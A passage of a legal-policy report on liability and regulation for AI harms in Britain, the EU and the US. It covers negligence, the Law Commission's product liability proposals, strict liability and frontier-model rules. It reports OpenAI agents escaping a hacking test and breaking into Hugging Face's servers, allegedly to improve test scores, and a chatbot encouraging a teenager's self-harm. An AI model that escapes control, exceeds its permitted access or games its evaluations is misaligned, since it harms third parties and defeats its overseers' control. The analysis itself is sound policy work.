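The Act leaves other claims open, and negligence is the obvious one for software. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports a panel's general conclusion that English law can largely cope without a special AI regime. Many victims could still receive nothing. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that where nobody was at fault, the loss stays with the person who suffered it.

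The claimant must first establish a duty of care. Manufacturers have owed one to consumers since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, an AI developer may owe a similar duty if it has created a "source of danger", and supplying software updates may show that it has assumed responsibility for users' safety. Pinsent Masons reports the panel's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A company whose chatbot talks directly to teenagers, with no doctor or teacher in between, would therefore find it hard to deny a duty to avoid foreseeable physical injury.

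Breach is harder to prove. The court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, and the industry has few settled practices to compare against. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, but a chatbot is not a person in law and so cannot be negligent. The claimant therefore has to show that people at the company did something wrong, such as releasing the system without testing it on conversations about self-harm. English courts can help by ordering the company to disclose documents that damage its own case, including test records, but the claimant will still need an expert to explain them.

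The claimant must also prove causation, normally by showing that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to make this kind of proof easier. The UKJT considers alternatives to the but-for test. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) discusses one of them, under which it can be enough that the breach materially contributed to the damage. That might help where a chatbot worsened a claimant's existing depression. Whittaker also covers the exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), which let workers with asbestos cancer recover from employers who had increased their risk, although no one could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. Courts have kept that exception narrow, and a claimant could not rely on it in a case about software.

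The expense of suing may stop a case before any of this matters. A losing party in England usually pays the winner's legal costs. Most personal injury claimants have been exempt since 2013, but lawyers working on a no-win, no-fee basis still risk months of unpaid work. Damages are lower than in the United States, and a judge sets them without a jury. Claimants also cannot easily share the expense. People who sue together over an injury normally have to sign up individually, as the hip patients did. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because there was no proof of what each of them had lost. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, argues that civil procedure of this kind protects technology companies from the people they harm.

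### Self-driving vehicles: the insurer pays first

Parliament has created one liability scheme specifically for autonomous machines. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who can include the person in the driver's seat. They do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

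The insurer pays less if the injured person was partly at fault. It can also refuse to pay policyholders whose own injuries resulted from tampering with the software or from not installing an update that they should have known was critical to safety.

The scheme leaves the difficult argument about software to an insurer and a manufacturer, both of which can afford experts. It would be hard to copy for chatbots because it relies on compulsory motor insurance, and chatbot companies don't have to carry a similar policy. The injuries chatbots cause are also harder to identify than a collision.

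### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission's review seeks reforms that would better achieve the purposes of the product liability regime, particularly for emerging technology such as AI (*Product Liability Terms of Reference*, 2025). The Commission published a consultation paper on 8 October 2026. Most of its main provisional proposals, listed in the Commission's *Product liability*, resemble the EU directive.

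| Proposal | Comparison with the EU directive |
|---|---|
| Treat software and AI systems as products, whether digital or on a physical medium | Follows it |
| Treat design features of social media and other online platforms as products | Goes further |
| Extend liability to fulfilment firms, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives | Follows it |
| Give courts a more structured test of defect | Similar in aim to Article 7 |
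| Presume a defect, subject to rebuttal | Follows it on defect, but without a matching presumption of causation |
| Share the risk where proof is exceptionally difficult | No direct equivalent |
| Create a new framework for psychiatric harm | Covers the same kind of harm, perhaps on different conditions |
| Compensate for lost data and for damage to property in mixed private and professional use | Follows it |
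| Keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products | Broadly follows it, though the directive lets states exclude the development-risk defence |
| Extend the long-stop to 25 years for latent harm, and restart it after a substantial modification by a producer | Follows it |

The proposal on platforms is directly relevant to the American litigation, where Judge Conway in Florida had to separate an app's design from the ideas expressed in it before she could treat any part of it as a product. A statute that named design features would settle part of that argument in advance, so a claimant could challenge endless scrolling or a missing age check without first proving that the feature was software. The EU directive probably covers many of the same features because they consist of software, but it does not name them.

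The Law Commission seems more cautious than the EU about easing the burden of proof. It accepts that claimants face "significant evidential hurdles" over both defect and causation, yet its main proposals contain a presumption only for defect. Risk-sharing may be meant to fill the gap. The term suggests that someone with a strong but incomplete case could recover part of the loss, whereas a presumption under Article 10(4) of the directive leads to full compensation unless the defendant rebuts it. A partial award would be fairer to a company that may have done no harm, but it would undercompensate some genuine victims. Much also depends on how rare a difficulty must be to count as "exceptional". If opacity is normal for AI, a company could argue that it is not exceptional.

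The list has no counterpart to the directive's rule on disclosure of evidence, but English courts already have that power.

As of early December 2026, neither industry nor claimants' groups appear to have published a detailed response to the paper. Law firms commented on the earlier terms of reference. Freshfields, which advises large companies, welcomed the Law Commission's promise to consider how reform would affect innovation. CMS's *Product Liability reform* noted that insurers need to be able to price the risks of AI. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* expected a significant effect on patients' claims as hospitals adopt AI.

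Members of Parliament want further reform. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The 1987 Act already stops a producer from using a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but the producer can still use one to make a business customer reimburse it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named inadequate liability and redress as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government has promised a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which will build on the Law Commission's work (Martin, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, 2026).

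The Law Commission's consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass an Act, which often takes years after a Law Commission report and sometimes never happens.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland may get the EU's rules much sooner. A 1987 order gives it the same regime as Great Britain, but many EU laws on goods still apply there under the Windsor Framework, the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU. The 1985 directive is one of them, and the Framework generally treats a reference to a listed law as including its replacement. On that reading, Northern Ireland must apply the new directive, though Legal 500 says only that it "may be implemented" there. As in an EU member state, an injured person would also need domestic legislation to sue under the new rules. The same chatbot could then count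 as a product in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

### The chatbot case under British law

If the 17-year-old lived in Liverpool, his claim under the present Act would probably fail at the first step, because a chatbot sold by subscription is unlikely to count as goods. His lawyers could cite the *Software Incubator* ruling, but that concerned a permanent copy of software, and he bought temporary access to a service. He would have a better case if the chatbot had come inside a toy.

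He would therefore sue in negligence, and in England he would have until his twenty-first birthday to start. The company would probably owe him a duty, since it could foresee that a vulnerable teenager might act on encouragement to harm himself. To prove a breach, he would need its test records and an expert. On causation, the company would again point to any earlier depression, and might argue that he chose to injure himself. *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008) weakens the second argument, because the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become depressed after an accident at work. If the boy won, he could recover for both the self-harm and the depression, perhaps with a reduction for his own share of the blame.

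He has a simpler remedy for the photographs. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content it supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage. This seems to cover an update that erases pictures. The sum would be small, but he could use the small claims procedure without a lawyer.

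The Law Commission's proposals would help him most with the self-harm. The chatbot would be a product, and he could sue without proving carelessness. The court might presume a defect, leaving the company to show that its chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. He would still have to prove that the defect caused his injuries, unless this was so exceptionally difficult that risk-sharing applied, in which case he might receive only part of his damages. His depression would fall under the new rules on psychiatric harm, and the photographs under those on data. The proposals are unlikely to help him if he is injured before a new Act comes into force, because Parliament rarely makes such liability retrospective.

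## Whether liability or regulation should govern frontier AI

The boy in the chatbot case was a customer, but frontier AI can also harm people and companies that never used it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test and had not told them to target Hugging Face.

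### What a hacked company can claim

Suppose Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to pay for its investigation, repairs and lost business. It could not use the EU's Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can claim under it. Even a person whose files the agents had destroyed might not win compensation under the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (Article 11(1)(a)), and a model still in testing may not have reached either stage. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on national fault law, which varies by country. French courts compensate purely financial loss in principle, but German courts usually require damage to a protected interest such as property, or the breach of a statute meant to protect the victim.

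English negligence law is restrictive too. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a cable and stopped the power to a steelworks. The owner recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace, but not for the profit on metal it could not melt while the power was off. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, refusing to compensate businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face would want to show that the agents damaged its property, and the law is unsettled on whether altering files on a server counts.

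Anti-hacking laws look more promising because some in the United States let the victim sue. But they generally apply only if the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to break into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that existing law is hard to apply to hacking that no human intended, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

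A lawsuit filed on 29 September 2026 may test this point. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face is not a party. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that about 700 agents joined the attack to get data that would improve their test scores. LASST says OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff who has lost money or property challenge a business practice that breaks another law. LASST claims to have lost the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023.

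LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to access computers without permission, and does not ask for damages. It also relies on California's AB 316, which removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously. That may not be enough, because LASST must still prove the knowledge that the anti-hacking law requires. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large). He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues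 OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Hugging Face might recover little, because courts usually limit restitution under the Unfair Competition Law to money the defendant took from the victim. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. As of early December, neither suit appears to have produced a ruling.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell treated regulation and the threat of a lawsuit as two ways to make people take precautions. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

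Liability works better than regulation when a company knows more than the authorities about its risks and the cost of reducing them, because the company can use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. AI developers usually know more about their models than the authorities do, although not always enough. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was behind the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters reporting cited by Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must supervise all companies, including careful ones.

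Regulation works better than liability if companies can often avoid being sued, perhaps because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace its source. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that liability could work in the Hugging Face case because the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills would leave victims with no owner to sue, though Lopez concedes that nobody has documented such an agent yet.

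A firm's ability to pay damages matters most for frontier AI. Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm to society would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution is well worth buying. But a firm with $10 billion can lose no more than that, however large the harm. The precaution would cut its expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, so the firm would be spending $200 million to save $50 million.

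This is the judgment-proof problem, which Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates on a far smaller scale. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because the example already assumes that the firm must pay whenever the harm occurs. Under that rule, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $40 billion to lose. Under negligence, $20 billion would be enough, because a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. Buying the precaution would therefore remove the whole 1% risk of a ruinous judgment rather than half of it. But this works only if a court can tell which precautions were reasonable.

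An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for, on the model of the state associations that cover an insolvent insurer's customers. This would give each company a reason to care how safe its rivals' AI is, but a careful company might object to paying for other companies' decisions.

Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together, since neither works well on all four counts.

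### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to solve the judgment-proof problem within liability law. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, incidents that do modest harm but could easily have been catastrophic. The company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe beforehand, because the catastrophe itself would bankrupt it.

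In the example, the firm could not pay $90 billion of the possible $100 billion. At a 1% chance, that is $900 million of expected harm it can ignore. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that its system causes a near miss instead. Punitive damages of $9 billion for the near miss would add the missing $900 million to the firm's expected liability. If the precaution halved both chances, it would then save the firm $500 million, the same amount it saves society.

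The $9 billion would be hard to calculate because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If its estimate were ten times too high, the damages would be too. Weil would also need courts to drop the usual requirement of especially bad conduct. The Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, that would suggest a ceiling of around $45 million, far too little for Weil's purpose.

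Weil is mainly concerned with harm to third parties rather than to customers, such as those of an AI doctor, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. His theory therefore fits the Hugging Face example better than that of the boy, who was using the chatbot himself.

American courts impose strict liability for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks advanced AI belongs in the same category because developers themselves admit that their safeguards are imperfect. Juries would then not have to study frontier research to decide what reasonable care required. A host and a user of the model might each be liable for the full harm.

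Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, not stolen data or financial loss, so a court would have to extend it to help Hugging Face. He stresses that OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, but if better ones would have contained the agents, the case looks more like ordinary negligence than an abnormally dangerous activity such as blasting with dynamite. The doctrine also usually excludes activities in common use, and AI agents may soon be common.

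The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants developers of the most powerful AI systems to be strictly liable only when those systems cause catastrophic harm (Tsalidis 2026, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*). This would spare developers most everyday lawsuits. But a company is least able to pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would also need compulsory insurance or damages like those Weil proposes.

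OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Politico reporting that Stanciuc summarises. The report does not specify the standard of liability, which matters because a framework based on fault would add much less to existing law than one based on strict liability.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, called at a hearing on 30 September for technology companies to be liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that this position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal anti-hacking statute. According to 葉, the bill would make a developer liable if it lacked reasonable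 safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and an operator liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

These are fault standards, despite the senators' tough language. They would still help a company like Hugging Face, because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent to hack. The bill also provides for criminal liability, which would deter people whose company could never pay the damages, and Murphy has raised the prospect of prison for executives. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

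### The objections to it

Strict liability poses the greatest risk to open-source developers. They publish models that anyone can download and alter, often for free, so they cannot monitor how the models are used or raise prices to cover claims. The model's developer, a cloud provider, the business that adapted the model and the user may all share responsibility. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that open models make this responsibility harder to divide. The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial free software addresses part of the problem.

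Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects special treatment for open-source AI. He compares such treatment to a discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that giving something valuable to the public does not excuse carelessness. This is a persuasive defence of negligence liability, but it does not show that a volunteer who took due care should pay for what a stranger did with the code.

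Insurance is another problem for strict liability, which is supposed to work partly because companies can insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as pulling back. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability is biased because it neglects insurance. Even if strict liability made AI safer than negligence would, the people it protects could end up worse off if the cost of insuring against injury rose by more than the added safety was worth. This argument is stronger for customers, who pay for a company's insurance through its prices, than for a bystander like Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's test and got nothing from it.

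Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that is liable for harm caused by its customers' products may prefer to build those products itself, where it can control them, and the industry would become more concentrated. Holding whoever controlled the risk liable, rather than always the developer, would reduce that incentive but revive disputes over who controlled it.

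Liability can also affect the benefits of AI, which Ramakrishnan discusses in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. If a model helps cure a disease, its developer receives only a small part of the value, so making developers pay for all the harm their models cause could discourage work that does more good than harm.

### Washington and Brussels

Opponents of new rules make opposite arguments in the United States and the EU. In September 2026, after several AI companies backed a slowdown in development, President Trump's adviser David Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. In Brussels, opponents of a liability law argue that existing regulation is enough.

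The European Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, said the Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had repeatedly said at a Dublin summit that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

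The case for relying on the AI Act before adding new liability rules is stronger than its critics allow. Shavell's analysis favours regulation where the harm could exceed a company's wealth, and the Act requires precautions before anyone is hurt. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, so legislators cannot yet know what gaps it will leave. The new product liability rules are also untested.

But fines under the Act do not go to victims. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market (Article 2(8)), which may have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could answer that it never meant the test to leave its own systems. According to Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, even the centre-right German MEP Axel Voss has criticised the Commission's enforcement and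 said companies are doing too little to keep control of their models.

The Socialists and Greens want both liability and regulation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and wants it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The Product Liability Directive already covers the charger, but the Hugging Face incident is closer to an explosion at the charger factory that damages the business next door. A law covering it would have to protect companies as well as consumers.

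### What regulators can do now

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines. About three weeks after gaining these powers, the Commission asked several developers about their safety practices, according to Uuk. The news service MLex named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

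California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely more on disclosure. Both require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state. Britain has no equivalent statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models in cooperation with developers but cannot fine them or order changes.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | UK |
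|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | No statute |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Compensation for victims | No | No | No | No |

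SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only exposes data would not qualify on that ground. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

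### How regulation helps people who sue

Victims don't receive regulatory fines, but they can use the breach that led to a fine to support a claim for damages. Under the EU directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, and English courts can treat it as evidence of negligence. Rules that require companies to assess risks and record incidents also create more evidence for claimants who obtain disclosure.

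Delaying regulation therefore weakens liability claims. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Suppose that in mid-2027 a hospital service's AI for ranking emergency calls puts a heart attack last. The patient cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk rules, because they don't apply yet, and would have to establish the defect another way, perhaps by arguing that the error was an obvious malfunction. The delay matters less for frontier models, whose separate rules are already in force, but it is less certain that a court would treat those rules as product safety requirements when applying the presumption.

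Some American bills would shield developers that follow safety rules from certain claims. Shavell opposed treating compliance as a complete defence. A regulator sets one standard for many companies, and with such a defence, a company whose system is unusually dangerous would have no reason to do more than the standard requires. An AI developer may also be the only one that knows how dangerous its system is.
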